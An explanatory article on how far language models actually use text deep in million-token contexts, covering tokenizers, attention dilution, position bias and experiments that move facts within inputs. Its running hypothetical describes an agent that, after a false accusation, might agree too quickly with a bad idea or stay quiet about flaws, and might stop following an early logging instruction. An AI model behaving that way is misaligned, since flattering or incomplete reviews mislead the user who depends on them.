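# Whether language models actually use information deep in million-token contexts

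## What a million-token context is, and what it means to use it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes everything in a conversation so far, computes a probability for each possible next token (a fragment of text), picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Its context window is the text it can take into account at each step. Developers of the leading models now offer windows of about a million tokens, enough for a few thick novels or a long stretch of work by an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands, opening files and talking with a user). The window's size limits how much text the model accepts, but a sentence near the start may fit inside the window and still have no effect on what the model writes near the end.

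### Tokens

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. Developers usually build the vocabulary by merging strings that frequently occur together in a large body of text, so a common word becomes a single token and a rare word is split into several.

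Each family of models has its own tokenizer, which splits text in its own way. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured the differences. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" takes five tokens in Google's Gemini models and nine in Meta's first Llama models. Across ten tokenizers, the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% on emojis and strings of digits. The kind of text mattered even more. For most models, a token of essay prose or code covered nearly ten times as many characters as a token of emojis. On randomly chosen dictionary words, a token averaged only 0.35 to 0.45 of a word, compared with the three quarters given by a popular rule of thumb.

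Two models with the same stated limit therefore hold different amounts of text, and Roberts and colleagues advise against comparing the limits directly. Capacity can differ even between models from the same company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for one of the firm's models, a million tokens is about 555,000 words on the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 750,000 words on earlier models. The same nominal window thus holds about a quarter fewer words with the newer tokenizer. If two studies each place a fact 500,000 tokens back but test different models, the two distances match only roughly.

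### Current window sizes

The nominal context length is the largest number of tokens that the developer says a model accepts. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives one million for Claude Fable 5.2, with up to 128,000 tokens in a single response. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November 2026. TrustList, a software directory, cites OpenAI's model pages in *GPT-6.2 Astra* and lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same three figures for the previous model. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists a window of one million tokens for Google's model.

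The product a person uses can lower the limit. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Fable 5 at 500,000 tokens in the chat application and one million in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A user who reads that a model has a million-token context may therefore have only half that much available.

A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, the testing firm Artificial Analysis estimates in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would make a million tokens about 2,500 pages. The two firms presumably assume different page formats. Anthropic's lesson for users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, equates a million tokens with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

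A million tokens is harder to convert into hours of work, because agents do not fill their windows by writing alone. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens a second, and at that speed a million tokens of uninterrupted writing would take about 2.7 hours. But opening a large log file can add tens of thousands of tokens in a moment, while an hour spent waiting for a test to finish may add only a few lines. If an agent's context grew by 50,000 tokens an hour, a rate invented here for scale, it would reach a million in twenty hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model as able to run engineering work for days, but gives no token counts for those runs. At the invented rate, a run of several days would outgrow a single window.

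### An early event in a long episode

Suppose an agent is moving a company's billing records to a new database. At token 50,000 the user notices that a table is missing, calls the agent useless and accuses it of deleting the table. The user's own clean-up script actually deleted it, as recorded in the logs, but the user never takes the accusation back. At token 850,000 the agent is still working for the same user. Everything from the first instruction to this point is one episode, meaning one continuous run of a model on a conversation or task.

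A human contractor would remember such a scene. A language model has no comparable memory that changes as it works, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during the episode in any ordinary deployment. Anthropic distinguishes what training stored in a Claude model's weights from what is in the current context, and notes that every turn sends the whole window to the model again. The accusation at token 50,000 can therefore affect a sentence at token 850,000 only through text that is still available, or through stored computations on that text, which serving systems keep to avoid reprocessing old tokens.

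"Text that is still available" includes more than the user's original words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, every message, the results of every tool the agent has used, and the agent's own answers. It can also hold the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in the context by default, while many older ones dropped it at the next user turn. Suppose that at token 50,500 in the example, the agent reasoned that this user blames others and that it should document everything from now on. In a newer model, that reasoning would remain in the context alongside the accusation, and it might matter more because it already contains a conclusion about the user.

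Information about the quarrel can also reach the agent from outside the original text. The agent may have saved a note to a file, or the software may have replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary (compaction), which may or may not mention the quarrel. If the agent began adding defensive comments to its code after the accusation, it will also see those comments again whenever it opens the files.

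The text can also be removed from the context window. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces may manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis, in which case the accusation would be among the first text removed. If no summary, note, later message or piece of work reflects it by then, it cannot affect anything the model does afterwards in that episode, however well the model handles long inputs.

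### Effective context length

Model developers warn that a model may not use the accusation even if it is still in the window. Anthropic tells programmers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, a decline known as context rot. To measure the decline, researchers need a task and a pass mark.

Let score(L) be a model's score on some task when the input is L tokens long. The effective context length at a threshold t is the largest L at which the score is still at least t:

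L\*(t) = max { L : score(L) ≥ t }

The invented scores below belong to a single model with a nominal length of one million tokens.

| Input length in tokens | Finding one stated fact | Combining facts from twenty passages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 99% | 93% |
| 128,000 | 96% | 84% |
| 256,000 | 92% | 73% |
| 512,000 | 81% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 66% | 41% |

The model's effective length for finding a fact is 256,000 tokens with a threshold of 90% and 512,000 with a threshold of 70%. For combining facts, the same thresholds give 32,000 and 256,000. A claim that this model "really" has a context of 256,000 tokens could therefore refer to finding a fact at the 90% threshold or combining facts at the 70% threshold.

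The definition can only pick out lengths that somebody tested, so we know only that fact-finding drops below 90% somewhere between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. If a score dips below the threshold and then recovers at a greater length, the formula returns the greater length. A cautious user would want a stricter version that also requires every shorter tested length to pass. The right threshold also depends on the purpose, since a lawyer searching for a termination clause needs a higher one than a novelist who wants reminding of minor characters.

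### Depth and total length

Depth is how far back in the context a piece of text lies, in tokens or as a share of the total length. When the agent's context reaches 850,000 tokens, the accusation has a depth of 800,000 tokens, or about 94% of the total length. In a real episode, each new message increases both the depth of old events and the total length, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

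An experimenter can vary depth and input length separately. Moving the accusation to token 840,000 of the 850,000-token input reduces its depth to 10,000 tokens, but the model still has to process the full input. Leaving the accusation at token 50,000 and ending the episode at token 60,000 also gives a depth of 10,000 tokens, but in a short input. If the model handles the accusation well in the short input and badly in the long one, depth cannot be the reason, because it is the same in both.

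A score at a given length usually averages over facts placed at many depths. A model that scores 81% at 512,000 tokens might miss about a fifth of the facts at every depth, or it might find nearly all of them near the ends and miss many in the middle. The average can therefore be far from the model's accuracy at a particular depth.

### Three ways of using earlier text

Most tests of long contexts measure cued recall, in which the user asks for something in the current request and the model has to find it. In the example, the user might ask at token 850,000, "What did I say when the table went missing?" This question points to the passage by sharing words with it and making clear that such a passage exists.

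Reasoning that combines many passages is harder. The user might say, "Go through everything I have blamed you for and tell me which complaints were fair." No single passage contains the answer. The agent has to find every complaint, including ones that share no vocabulary with the request, match each with the relevant logs, and keep track of the results. A model could pass the first test at a million tokens and fail this one at 100,000. The request is still about the past, though, so the model can tell from it that earlier text matters.

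Uncued influence is an effect of earlier text on the output when nothing in the current request refers to that text. In this example, the user asks for a review of a new design for the invoicing page, which has nothing to do with the missing table. The earlier exchange might still lead the agent to write a shorter review than it otherwise would, agree more quickly with a bad idea to avoid another confrontation, or be slower to mention a flaw that nobody asked about.

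Good recall of the accusation does not show whether it influences the agent's later work. An agent might quote the accusation word for word on request and still review the design exactly as it would have for a polite user. It might also fail to locate the original passage and yet write guardedly, because it has done so for hundreds of thousands of tokens and continues in the style of its own recent messages. In a needle test, an examiner hides a fact in a long text, asks the model for it, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. Uncued influence can't be scored this way, because a design review that is 15% shorter is neither correct nor incorrect.

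### The question to ask of the evidence

To find out whether the billing agent would have behaved differently without the accusation, an examiner can compare two versions of the episode. One contains the accusation, and the other replaces it with an ordinary message of about the same length, so that depth and total length stay equal. Each version needs many runs, because a model picks its tokens partly at random, and two reviews of the same design will differ somewhat even after identical histories. The estimated effect is the average with the accusation minus the average without it, on a measure fixed in advance, such as how many real flaws the review mentions or how often the agent agrees to a favour.

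The experimenter can build the version without the accusation in two ways, which measure different effects. The first is to replace that one message and leave the following 800,000 tokens unchanged. Any difference in behavior then comes from the distant message itself, a few dozen tokens among 850,000. The second is to rerun the episode from token 50,000 without the quarrel. The difference then also includes the effects of everything that followed from the quarrel: the agent's apology or protest, its reasoning about the user, its notes, and the user's tone in later messages. A model might be completely unaffected by the distant message and still behave differently in the second comparison, because the consequences of the quarrel kept reappearing in recent text.

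If the difference persists across many later requests, we can reasonably say the model has an attitude toward the user, meaning a lasting tendency to judge or treat them in a certain way. By this we mean only what the model says and does, not whether it feels anything.

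## Why a transformer may neglect distant text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and an operation called attention moves information between these vectors. If the accusation at token 50,000 affects how the model processes the design review at token 850,000, attention must have carried that information there, either in one step or through tokens in between.

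### Attention step by step

A layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, which training has fixed, to obtain a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another's key gives a score for how well the two match, and the value is the content that passes across. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, sets out the calculation for the token at position i, which draws on every position j from 1 to i:

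score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / Σₘ e^score(i, m)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in the key vector. The softmax formula turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to one. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. The layer adds the output to the token's existing vector (a residual connection), so the old content carries over. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately, without moving information between tokens.

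The sums stop at position i because of the causal mask, a rule that hides later text from earlier tokens. A token's vectors therefore never change once the model has processed it. If the agent later opens the logs and finds that the user's own script deleted the table, the vectors for the accusation stay as they were. Only tokens after the logs can combine the accusation with what the logs show.

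The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so serving software can store them in a key-value cache. As *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains, the model then computes a query, key and value only for the newest token and compares that query with all the stored keys.

Each layer runs several of these calculations side by side, called attention heads, each with different matrices. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so it computes 448 separate sets of attention weights for every new token.

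### Two paths from an early event

On the direct path, a head at token 850,000 gives weight to the accusation's own tokens and adds their values to the current vector. On the indirect path, the head attends to a later token whose vector already contains information from the accusation. For example, when the agent reasoned at token 50,500 that this user blames others, the vectors for that reasoning took in some of the accusation's content. At token 850,000, the model can draw on that reasoning, or on a token at 840,000 that drew on it, without giving any weight to the accusation itself.

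Each such step takes a layer, because a head in layer 10 reads values built from the output of layer 9. A chain inside the network therefore cannot have more steps than the network has layers. An agent can get around this limit by writing text, including summaries and notes, because the network then processes those words from the first layer.

### The dilution arithmetic

Suppose one token scores d points above N − 1 competitors that all have the same score. Its weight is

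w = e^d / (e^d + N − 1)

| Tokens in context (N) | Weight if d = 10 | Weight if d = 14 | d needed for a weight of one half |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 13.8 |

The token is the best match in every row, but with d = 10 its weight falls from 0.69 to 0.02 because it has more competitors. For the weight to stay fixed, the token's advantage must grow with the logarithm of N, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. Every tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points. Real scores also vary, and a longer context makes it more likely that some irrelevant token scores highly by chance.

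The assumption that all competitors score equally is harsh, though. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives the exact weight for unequal competitors as 1 / (1 + (N − 1) r), where r is the average of e^(competitor's score − target's score). If 99% of a million tokens score ten points lower than the competitors in the table, the weight at d = 10 returns to 0.69. The weight therefore depends mainly on the number of close competitors. An angry message might have few in a million tokens of database logs but would have many in a million tokens of conversation with the same irritable user.

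The same arithmetic limits the indirect path. According to *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025), the fraction of a fact's signal that a later token can carry is at most the weight it gave that fact. With d = 10, the reasoning at token 50,500 could give the accusation a weight of 0.30, whereas a token at 850,000 could give it only 0.025. Tokens shortly after the accusation can therefore absorb it best. By token 850,000 the reasoning is itself distant, but other tokens in the later work may carry the same conclusion. Fifty of them, each with a ten-point advantage, would together receive a weight of 0.56.

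In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution in a working model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of documents in its context and output the code of the document that answers a query. As the collection grew to about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of web search queries, the model identified the right document 95.8% of the time at about 45,000 tokens and 0.2% of the time at a million. The test is severe because the model is very small and the largest collection had about forty times as many documents as the collections it was trained on. Developers who sell million-token windows presumably train on much longer inputs than this model saw in training.

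### Heads, layers and sharper scores

A few heads can match the right text well even when the average attention weight on it is low. In the same experiment, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, at every collection size. The heads also became less accurate as length increased, but some of the model's errors evidently arose later, in turning a match into an answer. A model has hundreds of heads spread over many layers. Only some of them need to pick up a distant passage, and later layers can amplify what those heads pass on.

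Gollapudi and colleagues sharpened attention as the input grew by multiplying the scores by c·ln N, where N is the number of tokens and c is a constant. A token that scores g points above every other then gets N^(c·g) times the weight of each, so it keeps at least half the total weight at any length if c·g is 1 or more. Combined with a step that limited some layers to the most relevant documents, this raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%, about level with a conventional search model built on the same network. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one factor for the whole network isn't enough because heads need different amounts of sharpening.

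Ordinary models seem to adjust partly without help. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to about 4,000 tokens of background text around it. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the number of competing tokens rose more than a hundredfold and the number that outranked the fact rose about fiftyfold, but the fact's attention weight fell only to 44% of its starting value. In the table above, a hundredfold increase in competitors cuts the weight at d = 10 by a factor of 32. The decline was gentler in these models partly because each added token was less likely to outrank the fact. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that probability fell from 0.475 to 0.224. The models still became less certain of the correct answer as the background grew, and the experiment did not test contexts close to a million tokens.

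### Why the start and the end have an advantage

Dilution would weaken a passage wherever it appeared, whereas theories of position bias explain why the same passage might have more influence in one position than in another.

The causal mask gives the start of the context more influence. Every later token can attend to the first token, so the first token's content enters all of their vectors, which the next layer then uses in turn. No tokens follow the final one, but residual connections carry its content through the layers without averaging it with that of other tokens.

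Position encodings, which supply information about word order, usually add to the advantage of recent text. ALiBi subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to distance, with slopes that differ between heads. At a slope of 0.0001 per token, the penalty at 800,000 tokens would be 80 points, far more than any advantage in the table. The more common rotary encoding, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so the score depends on the distance between them. In trained models it also tends to favour nearby text.

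Transformers give some attention to tokens that carry no useful content, because a head's softmax weights must add up to one even when it has no relevant text. In most trained transformers the surplus goes to the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement of 46.7% of all attention on the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing reduced this to 4.8%.

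A head may place nearly all its weight on the sink when nothing matches and very little when something does, so the sink does not necessarily take half of every passage's influence. But the sink's score stays in the denominator, which lowers the weight each passage receives. This would affect faintly relevant passages most, and an old accusation is at best faintly relevant to a review of an invoicing page. Removing the sink may not remove position bias. Rizwan and colleagues found that the two changed independently in four models of about a million parameters each.

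### Position bias before training

In Chowdhury's account, the U-shaped pattern known as lost in the middle exists before a network has learned anything. A new network's matrices are random, so its scores are close to zero and token i gives a weight of about 1/i to itself and each token before it. One layer of such averaging treats all positions alike. After H layers without residual connections, the text at a fraction x of the way through the input has an influence of

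ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

The average influence over all positions is 1. With two layers, the influence is 3.0 at x = 0.05, 0.7 at the halfway point and 0.05 at x = 0.95. Adding layers concentrates the influence on the very first tokens. With 24 layers, the accusation has about a trillionth of the average influence by the formula, even though it comes only 6% of the way through the episode. The opening words have the most influence, and in a deployed agent these are usually the developer's instructions. Residual connections raise the middle from this extreme and add an isolated spike at the final token, which completes the U-shaped curve.

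Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048-token inputs, measuring how much a small change at each position altered the final token's vector. The measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. During 100 steps of training, sharp spikes appeared in the profile as attention began to respond to content, but the valley became deeper relative to the final token. In a fully pretrained copy of the model, the peak was about 1,000 times as high as the trough, compared with 100 times before training.

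The comparison with the pretrained copy is better evidence that the bias lasts than the 100 training steps, which are a tiny part of a normal training run. Both results come from one model of half a billion parameters on short inputs, without the long-context training that a developer would add. Both also measure sensitivity to small changes, and a model might be insensitive to a passage in this sense but still retrieve it when asked. The paper does not claim that the bias is insurmountable or that its measure tracks retrieval accuracy.

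Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from trained models. They treat each layer as a mixture

R = (1 − λ) I + λ A

where I leaves every token's content in place, A moves content between tokens, and λ is the share of the result that comes from attention. Multiplying these matrices through all the layers adds up every path from an early token to the final one, direct and indirect. An earlier theory by Wu and colleagues had left out the residual connections and predicted that nearly all influence would end up on the first token in a deep network, which is not what trained models show. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured λ separately for each layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average gap between predicted and measured influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell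 from 0.62 under the earlier theory to 0.09.

The two papers agree on the roles of the causal mask and residual connections but disagree about what counts as an explanation. Chowdhury objects that a theory which takes λ from trained models cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that uniform attention with a constant λ is a special case of their model. For long inputs, they argue, this case gives a declining curve with a single spike at the last token, without the broad rise toward the end seen in trained models. They also count position encodings as a cause of recency, while Chowdhury found them irrelevant. These findings are compatible, because rotating random queries and keys changes nothing on average, whereas training can produce queries and keys for which the rotation matters. The theory fitted to trained networks is more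 informative about deployed models, but most of its tests used inputs of only 256 tokens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to failed retrieval for future work.

A profile of influence can also be misread. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much the vector at each position contributed to the next word in four trained models. In early layers, the last fifth of the positions accounted for 30 to 40% of the total. By the final layer, the last token accounted for nearly all of it. The indirect path ends at the last token's vector, which by then may already contain whatever the model has gathered from further back, so this concentration does not necessarily mean that the model neglects earlier text.

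### What training can change

The optimizer adjusts queries and keys to reduce error on the training data, so a bias present at the start survives only if overcoming it would reduce that error too little. *FocuSFT* (2026) changed the fine-tuning procedure without changing the architecture. On a sample agent conversation of 4,096 tokens, the share of attention on the content of the context rose from 13.5% to 41.4%.

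Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Information Abundance Paradox* that useful context during training makes a model depend more on context. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions with eight documents placed before each question. When all eight came from the same field as the question, the models gave more attention to documents at test time and did better when the documents supported the right answer. These models also did worse without documents and were more easily misled by documents supporting a wrong answer. In models of up to 750 million parameters, pretraining on longer stretches of books likewise shifted the learning signal toward the attention layers.

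If this holds for much larger models, training for long contexts could increase the influence of everything in the context window, including a false accusation. But these experiments rewarded models for using documents relevant to the question, so they don't show that a model would learn to let an old quarrel affect unrelated work. A developer might well train a model not to do that.

### Layers that read only part of the context

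Comparing every new token with a million earlier ones takes a lot of computation, so many designs limit which tokens a layer can attend to. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,096 tokens, twenty such layers could carry information across at most about 82,000 tokens. Anything earlier would be out of reach unless other layers attended to the whole context. GPT-Neo, an older open model, alternated local and full layers for this reason.

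Kimi K3, an open-weight model with a million-token window, replaces most full attention with a running memory of fixed size. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of its 93 layers work this way, while the other 24 can still read the whole context directly. A memory layer multiplies its old content by a decay factor at each new token. At a factor of 0.99999, about 0.03% of an entry would remain after 800,000 tokens, and at 0.999999 about 45%. The network sets these factors from the input, so it can keep some content much longer than the rest, but new content has to share the same limited space.

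DeepSeek's current models combine selection with compression, in designs that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls Compressed Sparse Attention and Heavily Compressed Attention. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 41 layers of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash have access to the whole context. Of these, 21 score the stored entries and read only the top 512, while the other 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. At 850,000 tokens, that cache has about 6,600 entries, and an accusation of a few dozen tokens would be compressed into one or two of them together with neighbouring text.

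Both devices reduce dilution. A token needs an advantage of only 6.2 points to get half the weight against 511 equal competitors, compared with 13.7 against 850,000. But an entry ranked 513th gets a weight of exactly zero in that layer. A question about the missing table would probably bring the accusation into the top 512. A request to review the invoicing page might never do so, which would leave the coarse copy as the only direct path to the accusation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about the attention layers of their leading models, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

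Serving software can also delete entries from the key-value cache to save memory, usually those that have received little recent attention. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) points out that deleted entries cannot return and that most tokens are useful only for a limited phase of the output. *G-KV* (2025) found that the attention a token receives is intermittent, so its current attention is an unreliable guide to its future use. If the accusation's entries were deleted, the model could no longer attend to them directly, but later tokens would retain any information they had already taken from them.

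### Small weights and real effects

Mudarisov and colleagues also tested how much low-weight text contributes to prediction by keeping only the tokens with the highest weights at every head. With contexts of 1,024 tokens of web text, Mistral-7B needed only 14 tokens per head to keep its average prediction error within 5% of normal. Gemma-7B needed 226, but only 7 once the researchers rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one. Gemma's extra error evidently came mostly from the loss of total weight, and the content of the discarded tokens mattered little.

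This is fair evidence that ordinary next-word prediction depends on few tokens at a time, but weaker evidence that a distant event has no effect. Tokens were selected separately for each head, layer and position, so the model as a whole could still draw on many different tokens. A 5% tolerance on average error is also coarse, since an agent could omit one serious flaw from a review without much change in how predictable its words were.

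A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight if its value vector is large enough. Small contributions matter most when two continuations are almost equally likely. If "this will fail" and "this might fail" each have a probability of 50%, a shift of 0.1 in their relative score changes the probabilities to 52.5% and 47.5%, which would change about 25 of a thousand such choices. An accusation far back in the context could cause a shift of that size with a weight of 0.02, while a passage with a weight of 0.5 could cause none if its values contain nothing relevant to the choice.

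## Experiments that move a fact within the input

Attention weights are only indirect evidence that a model uses a passage, since a passage with a small weight can still change the answer. A more direct method is to move a fact to different places in the input, ask the same question each time, and compare the model's accuracy. The words and the total length stay the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the order of the text. Researchers have run many versions of this experiment since 2023, nearly all of them on cued recall.

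### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by a question that someone had typed into Google. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, the passages that a search system rated most relevant among those without the answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, by the position of the passage containing the answer.

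| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points lower when the fact was in the tenth passage than when it was in the first, and did worse than with no passages at all. The scores form a U when plotted against position, and the dip is known as the "lost in the middle" effect. The dip was only about 4 points for Claude-1.3, so models already differed a great deal in 2023. A larger window did not help, since the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the window scored within 0.3 points of the original at every position.

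Liu and colleagues also tested models on text without meaning. They gave them up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, about 15,000 tokens, and asked for the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. It scored 100% when the researchers stated the wanted identifier both before and after the list. This may have helped because the causal mask prevents tokens in the list from attending to a request that comes after them. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, which require more than matching a string.

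MPT-30B showed the U-shape even before it was trained to follow instructions, so that training did not cause it. The U-shape did depend on model size, because the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did best when the fact was near the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions did best when it was near either end.

### A re-test on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the layout with eight newer models. They used 20 documents, put the answer in the same five places and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. With thinking mode off, so the models did not write out long reasoning before answering, the gap between the best and worst positions in English was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.1 for GPT-5.2 (an OpenAI model several versions older than GPT-6.2 Astra) and 2.1 to 3.5 for the other six models.

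Chance alone could produce a gap of about 2 points. Suppose position had no effect, but between any two orders of the documents, a random 8% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 500 questions and five positions, the best score would beat the worst by about 2 points on average. Li and colleagues report a U-shape in most of the models, so there is probably some position bias, but it is small for the larger models in English.

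Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. The later test drew its 19 other documents at random from the dataset, whereas the original experiment used distractors that were relevant to the question but didn't contain the answer. But Liu and colleagues also tried random passages, and found that scores rose while the U-shape remained. Easier distractors are therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

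Averaged over the eight models, the gap was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. GPT-5.2 stayed below 3 points in all four languages, but DeepSeek-V4 reached 6.2 in Arabic and Qwen3-1.7B reached 9.8 in Spanish. A model with a small gap on one task can also have a large one on another. On multiple-choice questions, where Li and colleagues moved the right answer among options A to D, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

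### Moving the request

In the document tests, the question always comes last. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied its position in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of the input or in the middle, with filler on both sides, and used enough filler to bring the total to about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

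The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

| Model | Solved filler, 8K | Solved, 32K | Solved, 64K | Unsolved filler, 32K | Unsolved, 64K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | −90 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −20 | −94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −44 | −54 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −30 | −48 |
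| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −40 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −16 | −18 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −42 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −38 | −34 |

With unsolved filler at 8,000 tokens, every model except Qwen lost between 14 and 76 points, and Qwen had already lost 86 with solved filler. Each score is based on only 50 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Small changes are therefore weak evidence, but drops of 50 points or more are far outside that margin.

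Many of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem. Among the five older models, this was true of 76% of errors in the middle condition and 22% at the end. With solved filler at 8,000 tokens, all of Qwen's errors in the middle condition matched the answer to the last filler problem. Unrelated prose, which contains no other problem to solve, changed the five models' accuracy by at most 4 points at that length. At 64,000 tokens, it lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 30 points and GLM-4.7-FlashX's by 14, while the other three models' accuracy still changed by no more than 4. Zhang and colleagues accept that much of what they measured may be interference from distractors.

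In a control condition, the problem stayed in the middle and a copy was added at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end, so they could still solve it amid that much filler. Putting the second copy in the middle instead helped less. MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22% to 70% with both copies in the middle, and to 98% with one in the middle and one at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy for two of the four models retested. Of the other two, Qwen reached 84%, compared with its usual 94%, and GLM-4.7-FlashX reached 78%, compared with 90%.

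DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points in English when Li and colleagues moved the evidence, but lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens when Zhang and colleagues moved the request among unsolved problems. Both results can be right. When the question comes last, the model computes its answer from tokens that state what to look for, and attention can match them with a document anywhere in the input. When the request is in the middle, the last tokens belong to the filler, so the model has to work out which of many similar problems to solve, and the nearest text points to the wrong one.

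Results from *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in a long document, fit this explanation. Moving the instruction from the end of the input to the beginning or middle improved accuracy on gaps near its new position and reduced it on gaps further away. Accuracy therefore depends on a gap's distance from the instruction as well as its distance from the end of the input.

In the billing example, the question "What did I say when the table went missing?" at token 850,000 resembles the test by Li and colleagues. An instruction at token 50,000 to log every later deletion is closer to the test by Zhang and colleagues, because hundreds of thousands of tokens of other requests follow it. An agent could answer the recall question correctly and still have stopped logging deletions.

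### Thinking mode

Li and colleagues found that thinking mode flattened the position curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 on the document questions, and they call thinking models nearly immune to position bias. To see why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in 18, while the researchers found no explanation for the other 22.

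Reasoning may also help because a transformer's output is added to the end of its context. When a model copies out a passage while reasoning, the copy sits near the end, so the final answer no longer depends on text far back. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested questions that require two to four pieces of evidence and found that the worst-placed piece limited accuracy. Thinking models overcame this position bias but wrote about six times as much.

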